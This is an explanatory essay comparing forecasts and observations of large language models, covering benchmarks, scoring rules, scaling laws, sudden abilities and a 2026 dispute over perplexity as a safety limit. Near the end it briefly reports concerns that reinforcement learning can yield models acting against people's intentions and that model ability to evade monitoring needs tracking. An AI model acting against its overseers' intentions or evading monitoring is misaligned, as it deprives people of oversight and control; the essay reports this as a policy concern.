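# Forecasting what large language models will do, compared with observing them in use

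## Forecasts and observations as two kinds of evidence

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them for language tasks such as writing, translating, answering questions and producing code. Most people use one through a product such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

To learn what a large language model will do, people can forecast its capabilities or effects, or wait until it exists and observe it. Capabilities are what a model can do when someone asks in a suitable way, and effects are what changes in people's work, health, safety or institutions because others use it. Public statements about AI often mix forecasts with observations. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power behind the largest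 models has grown about fivefold a year, and that the same rate until 2030 would bring a roughly 3,000-fold increase. The fivefold growth is an observation, but the 3,000-fold increase is a forecast, calculated by multiplying by five for about five more years, and it holds only if the growth continues at that rate.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts, scenarios and observations

A forecast is a dated statement about a future result, precise enough to check later, often with a probability or a range. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. This forecast includes a date, a score and a named test, so people who disagree about AI in general can still agree on whether it came true.

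A conditional forecast predicts what would happen if a stated event occurred. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen to the US economy if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. Economists forecast annual growth of 3.5% by 2050 under the rapid condition, in which AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. If rapid progress doesn't happen, nobody will be able to test the accuracy of that forecast.

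A scenario is a description of a possible future, usually without a probability. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote four of them for AI in 2030. In the one with the least change, progress stalls, and systems quickly do tasks that take people hours but still make things up and need a lot of human checking. Bengio and colleagues present all four as plausible. Planners can prepare for a scenario, but if it has no stated probability, no outcome can prove it wrong. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking survey respondents for the probability of each of three conditions as well as for the consequences. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% probability. The respondents were 401 ordinary Americans, 69 economists, 38 people with a strong forecasting record and 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, according to the Forecasting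 Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey for general readers.

Direct observation is what people learn from a system that already exists. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Writers on AI harms also distinguish forecasts from observations when they label a risk "anticipated" or "observed".

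### What each form of observation can show

The cheapest kind of observation is a benchmark run, which scores a model on a fixed set of tasks so that researchers can compare it with other models. A high score shows that the model can do those tasks, provided that the answers were not in its training data. Bengio and colleagues find that most developers neither track nor disclose this problem, known as contamination. A low score is weaker evidence, because a model that fails under one wording of a request may succeed under another, and testers can rarely prove with high confidence that a model is unable to do something dangerous. A high score also doesn't establish that a model is useful. Bengio and colleagues point out that 90% on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt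 and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, after which nearly every new model scores close to the top.

Any score also carries noise from the choice of questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, it might have answered 55 or 66 of another 100 similar questions correctly. Statisticians express this noise with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For 60 right answers out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. For 600 out of 1,000, it narrows to about 57% to 63%. The interval accounts only for sampling noise. Contaminated questions would shift the whole range upwards without widening it.

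To learn whether a model helps people, researchers need to include people in the study, because a model's accuracy alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the model perform together, according to work that Bengio and colleagues cite. A randomised controlled trial assigns people or tasks by chance to use a model or do without it, then compares the results. If participants chose for themselves, the keen and the skilled might take up the model first, and their better results would partly reflect who they were. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so a difference larger than luck would produce points to the model. Researchers call this difference uplift when it measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it. A confidence interval shows how much of the difference luck could explain. If the interval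 for time saved runs from minus two hours to plus five, the trial leaves open whether the model helped at all. Even a clear result applies most directly to the people, tasks and model in that trial, and is weaker evidence about other workers with a later model.

Usage records, the logs and user counts that companies keep, are good evidence of how widely models are used. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading systems each week at 700 million or more in early 2026. But logs lack a comparison group. If people draft a million essays with a model's help, the logs don't show how many essays the same people would have written without it, or whether the essays got better.

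Incident reports document cases where a system failed or somebody misused it. A single well-checked example proves that a harm can happen, but not how often, because many incidents go unreported and nobody counts the uses where nothing went wrong. A rising count may only mean that more people have started reporting. Bengio and colleagues find that harms from scams, blackmail and faked intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

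National statistics on jobs, output and wages aim to cover a whole country, including people who never use a language model, so they mix the effect of AI with everything else that affects the economy. Karger and colleagues consider the economy-wide signal difficult to separate from ordinary fluctuations. They also observe that AI has spread faster than standard data collection can follow, so the figures arrive late.

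### Why a forecast rests on speculative information

All of these methods need a system to test or a use to record, and a forecaster has neither for the period being forecast. The philosopher Philip Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes three stages in a technology's life: research, development and introduction into society. At the research stage, scientists work on basic techniques and may not yet know which devices could follow, let alone what people would do with them. At the development stage, engineers design and build devices. More is known about possible designs, but there is still considerable doubt about which devices people will accept, how they will use them and with what consequences. Concrete applications exist, or are close enough that somebody can examine the plans, only at the introduction stage.

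Brey also distinguishes three levels at which one can study a technology, and the distinction carries over well to language models. The technology level covers the techniques themselves, here training networks on text. The artifact level covers what people build with those techniques, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool. The application level covers a particular use in a particular setting, such as a teacher marking essays with the assistant. Brey thinks engineers can describe the technology level well, including techniques that may come next, but that studying artifacts and applications requires projections. A researcher could therefore understand exactly how a language model learns without foreseeing that teachers would mark essays with it.

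What Brey calls the generic approach considers only features that will appear in nearly every application, so it can identify some issues early without guessing at products. When engineers were developing nuclear energy, for example, it was clear that any reactor would leave radioactive waste. Similarly, whichever language model products sell, one can infer that a program that learns from text will do worse in languages with little text to learn from. But the generic approach identifies few issues, and Brey prefers forecasting because it can identify many more. Critics of speculative ethics reject this preference.

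Forecasts rest on poorer information than observations do. Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, contrasts established technologies, for which there are data on existing products, uses and impacts, with emerging ones, for which there are only speculative data about future ones. Brey also expects foresight to be more reliable over one to five years than over thirty. This fits the contrast, because over a short horizon many of the relevant products already exist or are in development, so the forecaster has less to guess.

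Language models fit the scheme imperfectly because each new model goes through the stages again. Developers research the next model while hundreds of millions of people use the present one. Forecasters can therefore base predictions about the next model on observations of the present one, and they need to speculate only about how the two will differ. The difference is sometimes small, but forecasters cannot tell in advance when it will be.

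### From capability to effect

Many forecasts about AI combine several forecasts. Suppose someone predicts that language models will shorten hospital waiting lists. A model must first become able to draft accurate clinical notes (capability). Then a company must turn it into software that hospitals can legally buy (product), hospitals must buy it (adoption), and doctors must use it for enough patients (use). Finally, the time doctors save must go into seeing more patients rather than into other paperwork (effect).

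If each of these five steps is 80% likely, given that the one before it has happened, the chance of the whole chain is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 90% at each step it would be 59%, and with 70% it would be 17%. Every added step that must come true makes a story about the future less likely, even though the extra detail often makes it feel more believable.

Once a step has been observed to happen, it drops out of the calculation. After a test has shown that the model can draft the notes, four uncertain steps remain and the chance rises to 41%. It rises to 51% once the product is on sale and to 64% once hospitals have bought it. A warning or promise that someone dismisses as "only speculation" may therefore begin with steps that have already been observed, even if its last steps are still speculative.

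The arithmetic is easy to misuse in two ways. The 33% is the probability that waiting lists shorten by this particular route, not the probability that they shorten at all, since they might shorten another way. Each 80% must also be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. If a forecaster lowers the chance that doctors use the software because hospitals might not buy it, and then multiplies by the chance that hospitals buy it, the same doubt is counted twice and the result is too low.

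Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI systems which match human accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training before widespread use. Sarma and colleagues recall that factory-wide productivity gains from electricity lagged its first adoption by two to four decades, though they also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which makes electricity a doubtful guide. They suggest that a researcher who predicts human-level general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different things. Karger and colleagues similarly point out that every forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of what the systems will be able to do with a forecast of how far they will spread. They found that experts' disagreement about the long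 run came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure of a numerical forecast's accuracy is the size of its error. Suppose four forecasts of test scores are too low by 30, 12, 8 and 3 points, and a fifth is too high by 4. The median error, the middle value when the five are sorted from lowest to highest, is 8 points too low. The median is useful because one very large error has little effect on it. The direction of the errors also matters, because forecasters who are typically 8 points too low have a different problem from those who miss by 8 points in either direction.

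Many forecasters give a range instead of a single number, often one they believe has a 90% chance of containing the result. About nine in ten results should fall inside such ranges. If only half do, the forecasters were overconfident. The share of results that fall inside is usually called *coverage*. Forecasters can raise it by giving enormous ranges, so the width needs checking too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), language models predicted the results of economic studies from the researchers' published plans, and their ranges passed both checks. The ranges contained the result about as often as they should have, and were wider for the results that proved harder to predict. Coverage can mislead when there are few forecasts. With ten forecasts, three or more results would fall outside about 7% of the time even if each range truly had a 90%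 chance of containing the result.

Forecast ranges and confidence intervals are both often labelled "90%" or "95%", but they describe different kinds of uncertainty. A confidence interval reflects noise in measuring something that exists, while a forecast range has to allow for everything that might happen before there is anything to measure.

The standard measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to everything always gives 0.25. Small differences in score can reflect real differences in forecasting accuracy. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 965 questions about news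 events, of which 28.5% turned out "yes". Someone who knew only that percentage and always gave it as the answer would have averaged about 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186, and the best version that Turtel and colleagues trained to forecast scored 0.165.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines as one that gives the best expected score to the perfect probability forecast. Overstating or understating confidence therefore does not improve the expected score. If an event has true probability q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true probability, and the second does not depend on the forecast. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the best achievable average is 0.21.

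An average Brier score can undervalue skill at predicting rare disasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Forecasting the base rates, 50% and 5%, yields an average score of about 0.149. Predicting all the rare events perfectly, while still giving 50% for the coin flips, would improve that only to 0.125. Predicting only the coin flips perfectly would improve it to 0.024. A ranking by average score can therefore place someone who is good at predicting rare catastrophes well below someone who is good at predicting close elections. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least two more measures, calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more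 heavily.

The record of any forecast should include what the forecaster had already seen. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, distinguish predictions made before a process begins from "peeking", where the forecaster watches the early results first. Predicting a film's total takings after its opening weekend is much easier than predicting them from the script. Similarly, a forecast of a model's score on a benchmark that earlier models have half solved deserves less credit than an equally accurate one made before any model had been run on it.

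### Lack of skill and lack of information

The two parts of the expected Brier score correspond to two reasons why forecasts fail. One is the forecaster's own error, which practice and better data can reduce. Turtel and colleagues use a method that divides this error into bias (probabilities too high or too low across the board), missing information and noise (scatter with no relation to the outcome). They found that models with similar overall scores had different mixtures of the three.

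The other kind comes from facts that do not exist yet when the forecaster writes. Martin and colleagues contrast the return of a comet with the roll of a die. Better data and a better model can bring the error for the comet close to zero, but even the best forecaster can only give each face of a fair die a one in six chance, and will be surprised most of the time. To find out which one social life resembles more, they tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Their best model explained less than half of the variation, even though they had an exceptional amount of data about the users, the content and the past success of identical items. They could predict much better in simulations, but only with near-perfect knowledge of a very uniform system. Even a slight error in judging the quality of what was spreading sharply reduced the best accuracy they could reach.

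Adoption of an AI product also spreads from person to person and firm to firm, so it is probably more like a die roll than a model's training results are, though the analogy is loose. The difficulty of forecasting is clearer with inventions, because anyone who could fully describe next year's decisive training method would already have invented it.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that an outcome can be called unpredictable only relative to a particular body of information. They divide the gap between a prediction and the truth into parts that better inputs, better measurement of the outcome or a better model would remove, and a remainder due to pure chance. The size of that remainder is unknowable, since no one can be sure that all the removable error is gone. It also depends on the question. For example, a person's vote in the next election is easier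 to predict than their vote three elections from now.

One bad result rarely shows which kind of error caused it. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been exactly right, since such events should happen three times in ten. Comparing forecasters helps more. If several people forecast the same events on the same day from the same published facts, and some of them do better over many questions, then at least part of the others' error was a lack of skill. If all of them miss in the same direction, they may have shared a bias, or the deciding fact may have been unknowable at the time. The number of misses can also mislead, because a single unexpected model may make forecasts about ten different benchmarks fail, and those failures are closer to one mistake than to ten.

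## Predictable training error and unpredictable abilities

Developers can estimate how well a language model will predict text before they train it, but they are much less successful at forecasting which tasks it will be able to do. Companies use the estimates of how well a model will predict text to plan expensive training runs, while users, governments and safety researchers mostly want to know what tasks the model will be able to do.

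### Training loss and scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the measure of the model's prediction error is called the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The model's loss is the average over all tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers also call this average cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2,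 meaning it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links the loss to the model's size, its data and the computing power behind it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the form that researchers use most. With the letters simplified, it is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. Researchers find the other five values by fitting the formula to the results of small training runs. Each fraction is a power law, so every doubling of N or D shrinks the corresponding fraction by a fixed percentage. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no one could predict every word of a text from the words before it.

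The computing power needed for training, or compute, is proportional to N × D. If a developer divides a compute budget between size and data to minimize L, both fractions shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. The formula then reduces to L = E + K/C^γ, where C is compute, K is a constant and γ = αβ/(α + β).

In an invented example, three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.70, 3.30 and 2.98. If the floor is 1.7, the losses above it are 2.00, 1.60 and 1.28, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by a fifth. Extrapolating at that rate gives a forecast for a larger run before it is trained. But a floor of 1.5 fits the same three runs equally well to two decimal places, and the gap between the two forecasts widens as compute grows.

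| Units of compute | Loss with a floor of 1.7 | Loss with a floor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.22 | 2.17 |

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) describe scaling laws that fit dozens of training runs across several orders of magnitude, with only tiny deviations. They think these laws turned model development from trial and error into something closer to engineering, because a company can work out beforehand how much it will cost to reach a given loss.

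The two most influential studies, though, disagreed about how to use a growing computing budget. Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the number of parameters should grow much faster than the amount of data, while Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, developers who followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to differences in method, such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune the small models.

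Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how much to adjust the model after each batch of text. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the extrapolation on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are the most sensitive to their settings, so a forecaster who saves money by tuning them lightly may conclude that no law exists. Even with good tuning, small errors grow during extrapolation, and a model of 268 million parameters is still tiny compared with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion.

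### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were the first to set out in full the contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. They claim that a developer can forecast a model's overall loss, but not its specific abilities, the inputs people will give it or the outputs it will produce. They say that each of these points had already appeared in other research, and that their contribution was to put them together.

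Three-digit addition is one ability that improved abruptly with model size. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave correct answers less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model managed 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. A forecaster who had tested only the smaller models would have had little basis for predicting this improvement. DeepMind's Gopher behaved similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding where guessing would score 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. In a smaller jump, a Google model's share of correct computer programs rose from 6% to 13% when its size roughly doubled, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

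Ganguli and colleagues explain how a model's average loss can change smoothly while particular abilities change suddenly. They compare this with the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than a particular day's. Three-digit sums, for example, make up a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict, so the model could go from failing nearly all of them to solving most of them while its overall loss barely changed.

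Some abilities of a language model also remain unknown until someone happens to enter the right request, because the model accepts any text and nobody can try every possible input. Ganguli and colleagues found, for instance, that models built only to continue text became better at working as simple recommendation systems as they grew, with very little data for that purpose. They also describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players discovered that suitable inputs could make it discuss any topic, which gave them access to GPT-3's general abilities.

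This problem differs from the jump in addition scores because researchers knew they wanted to measure addition. No improvement in extrapolation will forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test, and even people observing the finished model directly will miss it until somebody tests for it.

### Whether the scoring rule creates the jumps

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues gave another explanation of the sudden jumps. They argued that a model may improve gradually while the scoring rule makes the improvement look abrupt. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰), and would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions. At 80% per token the expected score is about 11%, at 90% it is about 35%, and at 99%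 it is about 90%. The rise from 50% to 80% per token therefore adds only about 11 points to the score, while the smaller rise from 80% to 99% adds almost 80.

If this is right, researchers can fix the problem by measuring more finely. They can record how many tokens are right, or what probability the model gave to the correct answer, rather than counting only perfect answers, and extrapolate from small models whose test scores are all close to zero.

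The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much of GPT-3's jump in addition the scoring rule could explain. If every answer has three digits and errors in the digits are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Both assumptions are simplifications, since some sums have four digits and a mistake in carrying affects more than one. Measured per digit, the small models do better than random guessing, which would get 10% right, and accuracy starts to rise at much smaller model sizes. But it still more than doubles between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

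Multiplying accuracies cannot explain Gopher's jump on MMLU, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter. The jump might instead come from how the test picks the model's answer. If it takes the option with the highest probability, the right option's probability can rise a lot as models grow without changing the score, until it passes that of the most likely wrong option and the question gets full credit. For the score on a whole test to jump this way, many questions would have to reach that point at about the same model size.

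Some jumps remain even under a different scoring rule. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) accepts that another measure sometimes removes the jump, but cites work in which the improvement remained "stubbornly emergent". The harsh scoring rule can still be appropriate, because someone who needs a sum or a working program has no use for an answer that is 90% right. In practice, then, the ability does arrive quickly. A forecaster also has to find the smoother measure before the jump happens, when there is less evidence about which of several possible measures will be informative.

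### How often task scores follow the loss

If loss is predictable and task scores depend on it in a regular way, a forecaster can estimate the next model's loss from its compute, then use a second fitted curve to predict its task score from that loss. Researchers have reported some success with this method. Models with the same loss tend to do equally well on tasks, even if they differ in size and in how much text they were trained on. In the best cases, the task score y follows a formula such as y = a·exp(c·x) + b, where x measures the model's prediction error on a chosen body of text.

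Lourie and colleagues checked how common the best cases are by looking separately at each of the 46 tasks in an earlier study that had reported such a relationship. Only 18 tasks (39%) came close to the straight line. In the other 28, as loss improved, scores fell, rose and then fell (or the reverse), scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The tasks came from well-known tests, so the researchers had not picked them for being unusual.

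The straight lines were also fragile. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers must measure the loss on the same text, and Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of that text could change which collection appeared better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one training collection appeared to give better results when they measured loss on ordinary web pages, and a rival collection did when they used computer code.

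They then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, gave a clean scaling law in one group's results and an irregular curve in the other's. The groups had used many of the same materials but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, an ordinary statistical problem that more varied models would have solved. The CommonsenseQA result is more serious, because a forecaster could have found an excellent fit in one setting and had no warning that it would fail in another.

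The 39% comes from one set of tasks and models, and Lourie and colleagues say that their results describe current practice, which better techniques might improve. We therefore shouldn't treat it as the share of all abilities that people can forecast. But it does show that a forecaster needs to check the relationship for each task before relying on it.

### Attempts in 2026 to do better

One reason for the irregularity may be that average loss doesn't show how well a model predicts each token. For example, suppose one model gives each of two correct tokens a probability of 50%, and another gives them 90% and about 28%. Both models have an average loss of 0.69, but the second will be much better at a task that depends on the first token.

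In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to use this information by training a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast the task scores of language models during training. NeuNeu predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens, without assuming a particular formula. Its training data came from 144 language model training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks.

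NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve relating average loss to score. Hu and colleagues had given the usual method an advantage by supplying the actual later loss. NeuNeu's predicted ranges were meant to contain 80% of the results and contained 77.6%. In 76.6% of comparisons between two training set-ups, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would end up with the better score.

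These results are good, but the conditions were favourable because NeuNeu is given the first 20% of each training run before it predicts the rest, which Martin and colleagues call peeking. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that used only the early task scores, without any losses. Its average error on MMLU was 2.11 points, compared with 2.02 for the full version and 3.57 for the S-shaped curve, so most of the gain on that test came from the early scores. The token-level losses helped more on some other tasks, such as HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, where they reduced the error from 0.92 to 0.51 points.

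Model size is another limit. NeuNeu learned from runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It still beat the alternatives on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on a model with a different architecture. On that architecture, the S-shaped curve's error was about four times as large as on familiar models. These results are encouraging, though the largest of these models is less than a tenth the size of GPT-3.

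Another approach still uses loss as the measure but compares only models trained on the same text. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, settings, architecture or how they divide text into tokens. This would explain part of the earlier confusion, since several of the reversals appeared when researchers compared models trained on different texts. Lourie and colleagues do not test the finding themselves.

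The link between training loss and task performance is very useful to a developer choosing between two designs. The developer can train small versions of both on the same text, pick the one with the lower loss and expect it to do better on tasks too. The link is less useful for forecasting the next generation of models, because developers also change the training text. It also doesn't show which abilities will appear at a loss that no model has reached, so two future models with equal loss might have the same abilities without anyone having predicted them.

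*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate, because perplexity also rewards confidence. On ten questions with two possible answers each, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.51. A model that gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 45% on the tenth gets one wrong, but its average loss is 0.09, so its perplexity is lower.

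### Perplexity as a yardstick of capability

In late 2026 these technical questions became part of a policy dispute. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. The article included OpenAI's own measurements, which companies rarely publish. Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they recommended perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check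 it.

The case for perplexity is that it has remained useful for longer than most benchmarks. They soon saturate, but a loss can keep falling until it gets near its floor. In OpenAI's figures, perplexity also has some relation to ability. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce major new results in mathematics. Raschka notes that perplexity measures token prediction, not task solving, but finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

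Pachocki, the chief scientist of a leading company, used the trend to forecast "further transformative capabilities" once models reach about 0.68 to 0.7. He adds, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". The condition is precise, but nobody could say afterwards whether the forecast had come true, because it doesn't specify the capabilities. Ganguli and colleagues described this contrast between predictable training error and unpredictable abilities four years earlier. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value, in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

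Even the date when models will reach a log-perplexity of 0.7 is harder to forecast than the scaling laws might suggest. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one. Someone who extended the earlier trend at the end of 2025 would therefore have greatly underestimated the fall in 2026.

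This does not refute the scaling laws, which relate loss to size, data and compute, not to time. A company can spend more or find better training methods, and the formula doesn't predict either. Raschka wants to see the same measurements plotted against compute, which would help to separate the effect of more spending from that of better methods. The acceleration might also be partly an artefact, a concern that Mowshowitz reports from the philosopher Toby Ord. OpenAI admits that it used only a small sample of text for the measurement, taken from its own code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

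Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 paper made scaling laws famous and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because pretraining is only part of the training process. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code and receives rewards for success. The loss doesn't measure what the model learns at this stage.

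The figures strongly support this objection. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability that Anthropic uses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a later model, o3, also had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's chart, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed it.

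Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train, making the loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Comparisons between companies can mislead even if everyone is honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If one model predicts a word as a single token with a probability of 25%, its loss on that word is 1.39. If another predicts the same word as two tokens with 50% each, the probability of the whole word is still 25%, but the average loss per token is only 0.69. Measuring the loss per character would remove this distortion, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use, and the reversals that Lourie, Hu and Cho found suggest that the choice could change which model appears to be ahead.

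Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore like companies to also track how capable finished models are overall, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. A company can use a scaling law to estimate its next model's loss before training begins, but no similarly reliable formula exists for these additional measures. It would mostly have to build the model and test it.

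## Expert forecasts of capabilities, scored against results

No formula reliably predicts what the next model will be able to do, so researchers have also asked people to forecast it. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022, and in each of the three years after that. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from contests for the best American high-school students, and another was MMLU. The best scores at the time were 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% and 57.1% by June 2022. The results were 50.3% and 68%, both in the far tails of the forecasters' ranges. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought a score above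 20% on MATH extremely unlikely.

The contest's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which explains part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and that forecast had no such limit. The 50.3% that a model reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's range for 2026. Steinhardt's own expectations were no better, and he had been surprised that the contest's forecasters expected a score above 50% as early as 2025. On the other two benchmarks, the forecasters slightly underestimated progress at recognising actions in videos and slightly overestimated progress at recognising images altered to fool the system. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due, so the MATH forecasts would have looked much better if it had come out a day later.

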